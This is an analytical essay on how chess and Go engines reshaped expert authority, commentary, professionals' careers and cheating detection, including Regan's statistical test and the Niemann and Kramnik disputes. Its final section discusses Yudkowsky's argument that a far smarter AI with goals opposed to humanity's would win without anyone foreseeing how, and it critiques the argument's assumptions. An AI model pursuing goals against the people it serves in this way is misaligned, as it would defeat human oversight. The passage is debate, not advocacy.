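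A professional analysing her own games can rely on an engine much more, because nobody chose the positions to mislead it. If she disagrees with it about an ordinary position, she should assume it is right, since even a very good player is rarely correct in such cases. She has good reason to doubt it when its evaluation changes sharply as she plays through the moves it recommends, or when it reports a large advantage but dozens of moves bring no progress. She should also trust a short argument she can verify herself, such as a count of the empty points around a ring of stones, over an engine's estimate of a 99% chance of winning.

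## What happened to the experts' authority, livelihood and reasons to play?

Grandmasters used to be the final authority on whether a move was good. Now anyone watching can check a grandmaster's opinion with an engine on their phone, and when the two differ, the grandmaster normally defers to the engine. Chess professionals have nevertheless gained a bigger audience and new ways to earn a living. Go professionals have had a harder time. Their pupils can study without them, and Lee Sedol, the most famous Go professional, retired at 36, partly because of AlphaGo.

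### How commentators talk about engines

Anicker studied this loss of authority through live commentary on 11 chess events between 2013 and 2024. The events were world championship matches and Candidates tournaments, which decide who challenges the champion. He had 14 hours of video from 2013 and 24 to 30 hours from each later event, for which he picked four or five videos at random. The transcripts of all 271 hours contain 2.2 million words. For background, he spent three years following chess forums, interviews and talks by grandmasters and engine developers.

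Anicker used software that takes a word such as "engine", "computer" or "human" and lists the words that appear with it most often, sorted by grammatical role. This helped him find passages worth reading closely. Commentators said "the engine says" or "the computer says" 158 times. They also said that the engine or computer shows (25 times), suggests (18), thinks (17), likes (16), wants (8) or believes (6) something. Anicker concludes that they treat engines as having aims and opinions. He considers this reasonable, since the easiest way to deal with a chess program is to assume that it wants to checkmate you and has a plan to do it.

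The numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because "says" accounts for 158 of these 248 phrases, and people also say that a clock says half past three. The verbs that imply a mind (thinks, likes, wants and believes) appear 47 times, about once every six hours. The true figure must be higher, because these counts leave out sentences that refer to the engine as "it".

### Who decides what a good move is?

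Anicker distinguishes weak from strong agency. A program has weak agency if people treat it as having aims and opinions. It has strong agency if it also determines what counts as good play and who is good at it. In art, critics, collectors and established artists have strong agency, because they determine what other people accept as art. Early chess computers had only weak agency. Players talked about a computer's plans but accepted its evaluation only in positions that required a lot of calculation.

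He divides the history of chess into four phases and suggests that other fields could go through them too.

| Phase | Who judges good play | Period in chess |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is too weak to be useful | People | Until the 1980s |
| Hybridisation: people do better with a machine than without | Mostly people | 1980s to 1997 |
| Asymmetric complementarity: the machine is stronger, but people can still improve its play | People and machines together | 1997 to about 2017 |
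| AI superiority: people can no longer improve its play | Machines | Since about 2017 |

For the last phase, he points to how commentators qualify their praise for moves that the engine doesn't rate highly. They call such moves good "practically speaking" (24 times) or "from a human point of view" (5 times). During the 2024 title match, a former challenger said that ten years earlier he would have taken on a supercomputer with an ordinary laptop and his own knowledge. Now he wasn't sure that he would add anything to a supercomputer.

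The phrase "practically speaking" doesn't prove much, because players distinguished the best move from the move that is hardest to answer long before engines existed. Anicker's dates are also doubtful. He ties the last phase to neural networks, which changed chess only after AlphaZero appeared in December 2017, but commentators were already telling viewers in 2013 that their home computers knew the right move. He also writes, before he comes to AlphaZero, that by 2017 people could only make the engines play worse, which is how he defines the last phase. Engines with hand-written evaluation rules therefore seem to have taken over most of the experts' authority. Neural networks may have added authority over long-term plans, which grandmasters still thought they judged better than engines did.

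Anicker, the study's only author, reports no check by a second reader. He gives word counts for the whole period but not year by year, so the study can't show how quickly commentators became more deferential. It also covers only commentary for large audiences at the biggest events in one game. But his main claim doesn't depend on the commentary alone, because players who reject an engine's evaluation of an ordinary position are usually wrong.

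### The evaluation bar and the accuracy score

In 2013, the commentators on the world championship match worked without engines. They told viewers that they wanted to give the human perspective and were speaking to the average player. Broadcasters had a good reason to avoid engines, because once the best move is on the screen, viewers watch only to see whether the player finds it. But without an engine, distinguished masters puzzled over positions that any viewer with a computer understood better.

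The 2014 match introduced the compromise that most broadcasts still use. An evaluation bar beside the board shows how much the engine favours each side, but not which move it recommends. If White moves a knight in a level game and Black's part of the bar suddenly grows, everyone can see that the move was a mistake, and the commentators have to find out why. If they praise a move and that player's part of the bar then shrinks, they usually take the praise back. Anicker therefore treats the commentators and the bar as a single hybrid commentator, in which the engine evaluates the moves and the people try to explain the evaluations.

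The bar also changes how viewers see the players. Wilkenfeld wrote in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) that amateurs may know the best next move better than the players do and yet be unable to explain it. Professionals complained about criticism from viewers at home. Their complaint was fair, because a bar doesn't show how hard a move is to find. For example, a viewer with an engine could easily have blamed Caruana for missing his very deep win in the sixth game of the 2018 title match.

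An accuracy score rates a player's moves over a whole game, much as the evaluation bar rates a single position. Anicker notes that chess players didn't use the concept until a few years ago. Chess sites also define a "mistake" as a drop in the evaluation and a "blunder" as a bigger one. Vincent Keymer, a German grandmaster in the world's top 20, says that historical games aren't accurate enough to be relevant to modern play. This is a harsh verdict on games that earlier generations studied as models, but it could change, because a new engine can raise or lower the accuracy score of a champion who died decades ago.

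### Ten years of Korean Go commentary

*When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026) studies Go much as Anicker studied chess, but more quantitatively. It covers 609 YouTube videos from 2016 to 2025, about 1,900 hours in total, from two Korean television channels and several professionals' own channels. Kwak transcribed the videos with speech-recognition software and counted the sentences that name an AI or mention its output, such as a chance of winning or a lead in points. In a manual check of 150 of these sentences, 145 were about AI.

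In 54 recent television broadcasts, the engine's graph was on screen 98% of the time, but commentators rarely talked about it. The table shows the results for BadukTV, the only channel with videos from every period. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Period | Sentences about AI or its numbers | Share of these that name an AI | Sentences naming an AI, out of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
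| March 2016 – 2017 | 0.38% | 76% | 0.29% |
| 2018 – 2020 | 1.35% | 45% | 0.60% |
| 2021 – 2025 | 2.63% | 54% | 1.41% |

In Kwak's interpretation, commentators still cite AI's numbers but no longer name AI, because everyone takes the source for granted. The BadukTV data only partly support this. AI's name makes up a smaller share of the talk about AI than it did at first, but it has become almost five times as common as a share of everything the commentators say. The evidence is stronger when Kwak adds the other television channel, K-Baduk. In the latest period, 62% of the two channels' sentences about AI give only its numbers, as do 71% on the professionals' own channels.

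During AlphaGo's first game against Lee, a commentator thought that AI might take longer than expected to catch up with people. Now a commentator says, in Kwak's translation, "It says to block on this side now", using a Korean verb ending that passes on someone else's statement without naming the speaker. Some professionals display the engine's recommended moves on the board, point to one and remark that this side looks good. They still sound like the authority, but a viewer can't tell whether the opinion is theirs or the engine's.

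Commentators do claim authority on one subject, which is what a human player can manage. One said that a certain move would bring the chance of winning to 55% but that a human couldn't really play that way. Chess commentators make the same distinction when they call a move good "practically speaking".

### Why did chess become more popular?

Engines had overtaken the world champion by 2006 at the latest, but chess has more followers than ever. According to a Guardian essay that Interia published in Polish during the Geneva match, Chess.com, the biggest chess site, has 174 million users, though that presumably counts accounts rather than people who still play. The essay adds that chess once had room for one or two stars, such as Bobby Fischer or Kasparov, whereas several players are now famous without ever having been world champion.

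Anicker reports new tournaments and bigger prize funds but gives no amounts. The prize fund for the world championship match has shrunk. Kasparov and Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, while Ding and Gukesh played for $2.5 million in 2024, about a third as much after inflation. The new money comes mostly from other events. Chess.com runs events with prize funds comparable to those of the most important tournaments of FIDE, the international chess federation.

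Players can also earn money by streaming their games or analysis online, and some professionals now call themselves content creators. One of the eight players in the 2024 Candidates tournament, whom Anicker identifies by the initials H.N., said he "would not play" if he couldn't make videos about his games afterwards. Hikaru Nakamura was the only player with those initials. Anicker infers that such players earn more from streaming than from winning tournaments. Engines have also created a new job, since a presenter who isn't a strong player can use engine analysis to tell the story of a grandmaster game.

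It is hard to say how much of this growth is due to engines. Their superiority can't be the immediate cause, because they had been stronger than the champion for years before the boom. The evaluation bar is a more likely cause. Steinar Gunderson, a programmer who built a popular site for following Carlsen's games with Stockfish's analysis, told Wilkenfeld that chess on Norwegian television needed both a Norwegian star and the computer analysis. He said the drama wouldn't be there in the same way without the analysis. His account is believable, but he was talking about a service he had built himself, and few other countries had a star like Carlsen.

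In spring 2020 the pandemic closed clubs and sent players online, and that October Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a chess prodigy. Neither had anything to do with engines. Yearly totals can't separate their effects, but monthly sign-ups in countries with different lockdown dates might. Engines probably helped to keep the newcomers, because chess sites offer an engine analysis of every game they play. Online play also makes it easy to find an equally strong opponent at any hour, with or without superhuman engines.

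The growing audience has also changed the professional game. Organisers shortened games, introduced heart-rate monitors and a booth where players can tell viewers what they are thinking during a game, and backed Freestyle chess. FIDE has mostly kept to traditional formats, and Carlsen stopped defending his title after the federation refused his request for more games and shorter time limits. Chess professionals have thus lost authority to engines over what counts as a good move, and to platforms and their viewers over what kind of chess is worth watching.

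### Lee Sedol's retirement

According to Go Magic's *Chapter 1*, every Go player except Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had already beaten, was sure Lee would beat the program. Lee writes in Google's *8 years later* that he took the match for a casual experiment and expected to win easily.

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, three and a half years after losing to AlphaGo. Even if he became the number one, he said, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated", according to The Jakarta Post's *Go grandmaster says computers cannot be defeated* (2019). By then AlphaGo's self-taught successor had beaten the version he played by 100 games to none. On a television show in June 2020, he said more cautiously that AlphaGo had influenced his decision, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. Age may have contributed, since the engines have helped younger Go players more.

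He later gave a more personal explanation, telling The New York Times in a 2024 interview, reprinted by Artdaily, that losing to AI had in a sense meant his entire world was collapsing. The Asia Business Daily quotes him as saying that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, but that much of that had disappeared since AI appeared.

In a March 2026 talk at Seoul National University, reported in 김 (2026), *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어”*, Lee called the Go that AI has played since 2020 close to divine and said he could no longer bring himself to question its moves. He also said that he chose the famous move in his one win against AlphaGo only to make the program malfunction. Admirers still cite the move as a triumph of human creativity, but Lee said that it went against everything he believed about Go and that he would never have played it against a person.

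He has nevertheless become more hopeful about other people's games. He said in The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* that a player's personality and emotions are in every human move and that AI has neither, so "the human game can continue". When he met Hassabis again in April 2026, he said that he used to take pride in playing creatively but had realised after AlphaGo that he was a frog in a well, a Korean expression for someone with a narrow outlook. He also warned people not to let AI take the lead in thinking, according to 경향신문's *10년 만에 다시 만난 하사비스-이세돌···“AI로 새로운 르네상스” “생각 주도권 뺏겨선 안 돼”* (2026). An AI company organised the event where he made the first remark, and Google organised the meeting with Hassabis, which may have encouraged optimism. Lee's tone has changed more than his views, since he still thinks that people can't compete with the machines but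 now says that others have reason to play anyway.

### Go professionals and their pupils

Go teachers lost authority quickly. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) reports that when Ke Jie played AlphaGo in China that year, the professional Xu Ying remarked that her generation's teachers would never have allowed such an early corner invasion. The invasion became standard within a few years.

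In Korea, young Go players once learned as live-in pupils of a master and later at schools run by well-known professionals. The best way to study was to play a professional and then review the game together. An official of the Korea Baduk (Go) Association says in 세계일보's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부* that AI has completely changed this. Group study has gradually disappeared, and the Sosohoe, an old study group for professionals, has lost the basis for its activities.

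Some schools remain open. Ryu Dong-wan, a professional of the fourth rank out of nine, runs one in Seoul where about 30 pupils aged 11 to 19 train to become professionals. In 경향신문's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*, he says that engines are very convenient for reviewing games, but that children who always get the answer at once may stop thinking for themselves. He wants them to understand why a move is good before they memorise it, and he teaches manners, which a pupil studying alone at a computer doesn't learn. One 17-year-old pupil treats the engine's moves as model answers that nobody can fully understand, while another, a 10-year-old junior world champion, uses it only to check openings before a tournament.

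Lee thinks that engines have widened the gap between the best professionals and the rest because the best know how to use them, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해”* (2026). The measured gains in opening moves don't support him, since they were slightly larger for the weakest professionals, but he could still be right about the middle game. If so, lower-ranked professionals have lost out as competitors as well as teachers.

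None of this shows what Go professionals now earn. For Japan, the clearest evidence on livelihoods is the earlier retirement of some shogi professionals.

### Is the struggle enough?

Human chess survived, according to the usual explanation, because people care about people. Anicker, who takes this view, argues that spectators identify with a player who is nervous, makes a terrible mistake and suffers for it, and that they don't believe an engine minds losing. Wilkenfeld similarly argues that chess is a battle of ideas only because the players can be wrong.

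In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz explains in *Go Lives* is worth roughly one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the other two. KataGo was already known to be stronger, but the handicap made the result uncertain again, and this was apparently enough to make people care about it.

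But this explains why people watch better than it explains why experts devote their lives to a game. The chess master Siegbert Tarrasch wrote in 1935 that chess lies on the borderline between game, art and science. Anicker accepts that players no longer have a leading role in the science. The Guardian essay complains that a great intellectual tradition has been thrown away. In the 1970s and 1980s, it says, players argued about openings for years in the periodical *Chess Informant*, sometimes without reaching a conclusion. Now they type the moves into a computer and get the answer.

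The rivalry between styles still has some meaning, despite the complaint that it has lost it. The same essay describes the Geneva match as a contest between an irresistible attacker and an immovable defender. Chess has instead lost the rivalry between schools that each claimed to be right about the game. A player can still prefer to attack, but she can't argue for long that attacking is correct when the engine rates other moves higher.

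The rest of the complaint is well founded, because people's behavior has changed too. In Korea, professionals gave up much of their group study. This loss affects more people than the one Lee described in 2019, because only a handful of professionals could ever hope to be the best in the world, while far more could enjoy working out the best move with friends.

How much players mind being outplayed by machines may depend on what they were used to. Lee had spent two decades in a game where no machine could challenge a professional. Judit Polgár, who prepared on paper as a child and had to start using engines in the early 2000s, told Wilkenfeld that it was a struggle because the computer often showed that her creative ideas weren't good. Carlsen is younger, and engines were already stronger than people when he reached the top. Jacobs notes in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the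 rules* that Carlsen too cited a lack of motivation when he gave up his title. But Carlsen kept competing, won a leading slow tournament in 2025 and still heads the rating list.

Shin, also of the younger generation, said at an event marking ten years since AlphaGo that he used to play simply to win, but now wants to play Go that he can explain. This reason to play doesn't depend on beating the engine or discovering something it hasn't found.

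These are the views of a few famous people. For a book about Go after AlphaGo, the Korean writer Jang Kang-myung interviewed 30 current and former professionals and six other experts, according to the bookseller Librairie Coréenne. Interviews after the event can't show how much players' motivation has changed, though, because players may remember the old days as better than they were. A survey that followed players over the years would be better, as long as it kept including those who quit, since today's professionals are the ones who found a reason to stay.

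## How do players trust one another when anyone can consult an engine?

Anyone with a phone can now cheat in a few seconds by getting better advice than the world champion could give. Officials occasionally find the phone. Firstpost reported that in October 2024 the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko hid one in the toilet at a tournament and used it during his games. More often, a suspicious player's only evidence is the strength of the opponent's moves, but an honest player can also make strong moves on an exceptionally good day.

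Players already suspected one another of using engines before phones could run superhuman ones. During the 2006 world chess championship match, Veselin Topalov claimed that Vladimir Kramnik was consulting a program during bathroom trips. Kramnik won the match and was later cleared, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Ken Regan ’81*. No statistical method for detecting computer help existed at the time, and the dispute led Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master, to develop one.

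### How much one move is worth

Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, estimated how much a cheat gains from very little help. He had two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, play each other while a full-strength copy occasionally chose a move for White. Without help, White scored 0.51 points a game. The score rose to 0.71 with one well-chosen move and to 0.82 with two.

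A weakened engine doesn't make quite the same mistakes as a person. Players rated 1500 make big mistakes, so a single correction helps them more than it helps a grandmaster. But a grandmaster may not need to be shown a move. If an accomplice signals that the position contains a win, she can look for it herself, and without a signal she knows not to waste time looking.

### Regan's test, step by step

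FIDE uses two stages of testing, which Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system*, explained for tournament officials.

1. The screening software runs an engine for a fixed amount of work on each position, normally from turn 9 to turn 60. It counts how often the player chose the engine's first move and how much her other moves lost on average.
2. It compares these figures with what is normal for her rating. A player rated 1400 matches the engine about 39% of the time, one rated 2100 about 50%, and one rated 2800 about 61%.
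3. It converts the result to a scale on which 50 is normal and the standard deviation is 5, the same as for the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. An honest player scores 65 or more about once in 750 times, and 70 or more about once in 30,000.
4. If the score is high and there are other grounds for suspicion, the full test examines the particular positions she faced. From the engine's evaluation of each possible move and the player's rating, a model estimates the probability that she would play it.
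5. These probabilities give an expected number of matches and an expected average error, which the test compares with what she actually did.

*Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) gives the formula for the matches:

z = (M − Σr) / √(Σ r(1 − r))

Here M is the number of moves that matched the engine's first choice, r is the predicted probability of a match in one position, and Σ is the sum over all positions. The denominator is the standard deviation, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the player's matches exceeded the predicted number. The test calculates a similar score for the size of the player's errors.

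Suppose a player faces 200 positions in seven games. In 40 of them the best move is obvious and she has a 90% chance of finding it. In the other 160 her chance is 40%. The expected number of matches with the engine is 36 + 64 = 100, with a standard deviation of about 6.5, so if she matches it 126 times, her z-score is 4.0. If 80 of the positions are obvious instead of 40, the expected number rises to 120, the standard deviation falls to 6, and the same 126 matches give a z-score of only 1.0. Regan says the most common outcome of a full test is finding that the player had easier positions than usual.

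He considers a z-score of 2.5 the minimum for statistics to add strong support to other evidence, and 5 the level at which statistics alone might justify a verdict. Officials have to use judgement for scores in between.

An opponent's own check at home with an engine is much less reliable than this procedure. An engine's top choice changes as it searches, so the opponent may count a move as a match if it was the top choice at any point. He may also pick out the one stretch of the game where the moves matched. Regan's screening avoids both errors by fixing the engine's settings and the range of moves beforehand.

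### Why rare help escapes

In the same example, a player who took one engine move per game would add at most seven matches over seven games, which would raise her z by about 1.1. A z of 1.1 is unremarkable. Her expected z would reach 4 only after about 96 games, or after more than 1,500 if she took an engine move in just one game out of four.

(Each game contributes a variance of about 6, so after n games the expected z is n × f / √(6n), where f is the average number of extra matches per game.)

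The error test may do somewhat better, because a clever cheat asks for help when she would otherwise make a large mistake. But honest players also avoid large mistakes in their good games. A normal z therefore makes constant use of an engine unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against an occasional glance at a phone.

### How many flagged players are guilty?

Suppose 100 of 100,000 players cheat, and a test catches half of them. If the test wrongly flags one honest player in 10,000, it flags 50 cheaters and about 10 honest players, so five in six flagged players are guilty. If it wrongly flags one honest player in 1,000, it flags about 100 honest players, and only a third of the flagged players are guilty.

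The share of players who cheat matters just as much. Regan estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in games in person, and about one in 50 online. The table applies the same invented test to different groups of 100,000 players.

| Players who cheat | False-alarm rate | Guilty players flagged | Honest players flagged | Share of flagged players who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
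| 10 (in person, Regan's lower estimate) | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 2,000 (online, Regan's estimate) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 98 | 91% |

So a result that justifies closing an online account may be too weak to ban someone from tournaments.

Testing many players will also produce some alarming scores by chance. Regan estimates that FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so about three honest players should score 70 or more on the screening scale. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s scored 75 but took only 4 points from 9 games.

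Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, according to Keren. This number doesn't give a rate of cheating, because many of the site's accounts are inactive and a banned player can open another one. It also doesn't show how often the site is wrong. If 99.9% of the closures were correct, the site would still close about 100 honest players' accounts a month.

### FIDE's rules and penalties

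FIDE's Fair Play Commission investigates suspected cheating and reports to a separate Ethics and Disciplinary Commission, which decides on guilt and punishment. The Fair Play Regulations in force since 18 November 2024 also give the Fair Play Commission jurisdiction over false accusations. A player who makes a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation can be banned.

Shevchenko's tournament expelled him and turned his two draws into losses. FIDE later banned him for three years, with one year suspended, and its appeal chamber took away his grandmaster title. He was the fourth player to lose the title, according to TarjeiJS in *FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case*. The active part of his ban ended on 18 October 2026. Igor Rausis, an earlier offender, was banned for six years.

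### Carlsen and Niemann

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis and withdrew from the tournament the next day. Three weeks later Carlsen said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had admitted. Niemann had admitted cheating online at 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating in person.

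On 4 October Chess.com published a report alleging that Niemann had cheated in more than 100 online games. It cited Regan to support some of these findings. Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million and also cited Regan, TIME reported.

Both sides could do so because whether Niemann cheated online and whether he cheated in person were separate questions. According to ChessBase, Regan analysed a tournament Niemann had played in Havana earlier that year and found his accuracy almost exactly what his rating predicted. That is good evidence against heavy engine use in Havana. It can't rule out that he received a signal or two in St. Louis, but nobody has produced evidence that he did.

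A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann play on its site again but stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged there was no conclusive evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game and said he was willing to play him. FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but acquitted him of making a reckless accusation.

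### Kramnik's accusations

Kramnik, who had himself been accused of cheating in 2006, began posting about suspected online cheating in 2023. He wrote mostly about Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz event for titled players. In May 2024 he published a list of 12 top players under a heading that called the event "Cheating Tuesdays". That October he publicly asked Chess.com whether it had allowed the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky to use an engine. The Czech grandmaster David Navara, whom Kramnik had also posted about, told FIDE that the affair had caused him panic attacks and suicidal thoughts.

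Kramnik relied heavily on streaks of unusually good results, which are easy to overinterpret. A hypothetical player who wins 90% of her games should have about 15 winning streaks of 40 or more in 10,000 games. Someone who finds one of these streaks afterwards and calculates the odds of winning 40 particular games in a row will get about 1 in 68, and the same calculation soon makes longer streaks look impossible.

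Experts consulted by the Fair Play Commission concluded that the streaks of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the players Kramnik had questioned, were consistent with normal play. David Smerdon, the grandmaster who beat Komodo at knight odds, applied Kramnik's parameters to Chess.com's top 50 blitz players and found nothing unusual. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. Kramnik replied that the experts had misunderstood his method, which looks for streaks of "overperformance", not just wins.

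Naroditsky died at his home in Charlotte, North Carolina, in October 2025, aged 29. In his last livestream he had said that since Kramnik's allegations, "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions", according to Firstpost. The medical examiner ruled the death an accident. Silver (2026), in *Medical verdict*, quotes the finding that the cause was a probable disturbance of the heart's rhythm due to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that had probably reached his heart. Methamphetamine and kratom, a plant-based drug, contributed, at levels not considered lethal. Friends told FIDE that the accusations had deeply distressed him, but the examiner did not attribute his death to them, and the Fair Play Commission said explicitly that it was not implying a causal link.

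FIDE's management filed a complaint against Kramnik on 10 November 2025. Three members of the ethics commission ruled on it on 3 July 2026, in FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026). They unanimously found him guilty of cyberbullying and of failing to act as a role model. By two votes to one they also convicted him of six other offences, including reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating, and acquitted him of three.

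The commission said that nobody could prove his method wrong while he kept parts of it undisclosed. The majority held that even if his figures justified a private inquiry, they didn't justify naming people in public, and that he should have used FIDE's confidential procedure. The commission also pointed out that nobody else who runs a detection system publishes suspicious figures about named players.

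Kramnik said in his defence that he had published accurate statistics and asked for an investigation, and that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored him. The chairman, Khaled Arfa, largely agreed in his dissent, arguing that statistics are not an accusation and that remarks by other leading players gave Kramnik reasonable grounds for suspicion. Fabiano Caruana had written that he didn't respect Titled Tuesday because cheating there went unchecked, Anish Giri had mentioned a "chess mafia", and Alireza Firouzja had said of Naroditsky, "This guy should be banned or something". But Arfa had also joined the unanimous bullying verdict, which describes "Cheating Tuesdays" as an explicit allegation of cheating, and that is hard to reconcile with his dissent. The remarks are also weak grounds for suspecting a particular person. Firouzja's was about Naroditsky himself, but the decision quotes no reason for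 it. Caruana's was about the whole event, and if 2% of players cheat online, 98% of those on a list drawn at random are honest.

The commission banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for four years and a €25,000 fine. Kramnik appealed within a week, complaining that the commission that banned him had denied him a proper hearing and withheld key documents (Mail.ru, *Владимир Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию FIDE*). He has filed a civil claim against FIDE for 553,400 Swiss francs (Kommersant, *Владимир Крамник хочет отсудить у FIDE $675 тыс*). The Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne scheduled his appeal for 4 December 2026 (RIA Novosti, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*, 2026).

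## What does the experience of chess suggest for other fields?

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, computers did not go on to beat people at everything else, though it seemed at the time that they soon would. MIT Technology Review's *What the history of AI tells us about its future* (2022) explains that Deep Blue belonged to a tradition of hand-written rules, which worked badly in unpredictable everyday situations. For example, a credit card company's program might issue a card to a dog because its programmers hadn't imagined that one would apply.

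The lessons people draw from chess today are mostly more cheerful. Stafford offers chess as "a message of hope" for anyone worried about AI. Ján Markoš, a longtime Slovak national team player, argues in *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno* (2026) that chess players can inspire everyone else in how to work with AI. Francisco Toro, in Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment*, calls chess as good a road map as any for lawyers, doctors, engineers and writers. But the 1997 prediction was mistaken because it, too, treated chess as typical of intellectual work.

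### Will people stay involved?

Chess players kept their place after engines overtook them. Anicker warns against expecting this everywhere and picks out two features of chess that mattered.

People value human participation in chess for its own sake. In radiology, one writer argues, the accuracy of the diagnosis matters, and nobody needs to identify with whoever made it. He expects people to keep a central place in art, sport, religion, friendship and love, but to find it much harder to keep one in fields that exist mainly for their results.

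Chess also has a clear, accepted measure of skill, which mostly affects how fast people hand over authority to AI. Anyone who doubts that an engine is stronger can play against it. Stock traders have a similar measure. Anicker thinks skill in journalism or software development is harder to judge, so people in those fields can resist handing over authority for longer by stressing what AI does badly or by redefining the job around what humans do. In poetry, people may be able to resist indefinitely.

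The table extends his argument to fields that he mentions only briefly.

| Field | Is human participation valued for itself? | Is there an accepted measure of skill? | Likely result if AI becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, athletics | Yes | Yes | People keep competing, and few dispute that machines are better |
| Poetry | Yes | No | People stay and keep much of their authority |
| Stock trading | No | Yes | Machines take over quickly |
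| Radiology | Mostly not | Partly, since some errors come to light much later | Machines take over the reading of scans, but slowly |
| Research mathematics | Partly | For whether a proof is correct, but not for whether it matters | Mixed |

A single field can contain jobs of both kinds. Tennis fans come to watch people play, but Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025 because people only wanted correct calls from them. Similarly, chess players kept their audience while engines took over judging which player had the better position.

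Radiology could divide in the same way. Even if a program reads every scan, someone has to answer for the diagnosis and discuss it with the patient. A commenter on Toro's essay asked his doctor about this, and the doctor expected to "specialize in taking responsibility". That would be a different job from the one radiologists trained for, and a hospital might need fewer people to do it.

Toro is more optimistic and predicts that the lawyers and doctors of 2050 will be much better than today's, just as engines have raised the best chess players to what he calls a nearly superhuman level. The measured gains don't support anything so dramatic, since elite chess players improved only slowly and Go professionals improved mainly in the first part of the game.

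The comparison between chess and medicine is also flawed. Chess players still need their own skill because the rules forbid them to use an engine during a game, but a hospital has no reason to stop a doctor from consulting a better adviser. Toro himself expects that treating a patient without consulting an AI will come to look unprofessional. His doctor of 2050 is therefore more like the human in a centaur team, who plays with an engine's help, than like Magnus Carlsen.

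### How long do human–machine teams stay ahead?

Centaurs did better than engines alone in the 2000s, but by 2017 their advantage was too small to detect. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, applied this history to programming. He said software engineering was already in its centaur phase. He thought demand for engineers might even rise during this phase, but that the phase could be very brief.

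Experiments outside chess have had similar results. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Together they tended to beat both when the people alone were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI when the AI alone was better.

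This is what you would expect from overriding a chess engine, because when you disagree with a much better adviser, you are usually the one who is wrong.

The results also depended on the task. Teams did worse when they had to make a decision, such as classifying an image, and better when they had to create something. Choosing a chess move is a decision, while programming and research involve a good deal of both deciding and creating. The experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about a programmer who has worked with current models every day for a year.

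Humans may also remain useful for longer in programming than in chess because the goal is less clear. A centaur always knew that the aim was to win the game, but a programmer has to find out what the customer wants, and the customer may not know until he has seen a first version and disliked it. Software can therefore pass every test and still not do what the customer needs. AI could get better at working out what customers want, but it has no test of success as simple as checkmate.

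In fields where the goal is fixed, the human contribution will probably shrink as it did in chess, but not on the same timetable. How long centaurs (teams of a human and an engine) lasted depended on how fast chess engines improved, and there is no reason to expect AI to improve at the same rate in programming or medicine.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer whose idea led to the Deception Chess games, used chess to make a more worrying argument in a 2008 blog post. He wrote that he could call Kasparov a highly intelligent player because he expected Kasparov's moves to lead to a win, even though he couldn't predict the moves themselves. If he could predict every move, he would be as good a player as Kasparov.

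Yudkowsky has since applied this to AI that is much more intelligent than people. Sceptics often ask how such a system would defeat humanity. He replies that not knowing the method is no reason to expect a different result, just as an amateur playing Stockfish should expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them.

As a claim about chess this is correct, and the numbers are striking. A player rated 2800 chooses the same move as the engine about 61% of the time. If that rate applied independently to every move, her chance of correctly naming 30 engine moves in a row would be

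0.61³⁰ ≈ 0.0000004

or less than one in two million. Yet the rating formula predicts that the engine would take about 99 of every 100 points against her.

The prediction depends on several things that everyone takes for granted in chess.

- The engine's goal is known, and it is the opposite of its opponent's. Had someone built Stockfish to lose, its skill would predict a loss. An AI's intelligence gives people a reason to expect defeat only if it is pursuing something that conflicts with what they want.
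- The two sides start level. A grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time should still beat Leela, so a forecast has to take account of what each side has at the start as well as how skilled it is.
- The game goes on until somebody wins. The engine's opponent has no legal move that stops the engine from running.
- There is a record of past results. Even a long record can mislead, since KataGo's gave no hint of its weakness with rings of stones.

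The disagreement about dangerous AI is largely about the first two of these. Yudkowsky has separate arguments that a very capable AI would pursue goals that people don't share, and chess doesn't support them. The chess argument shows only that "you can't tell me how it would win" is a poor objection once someone has given good reasons to expect a contest.

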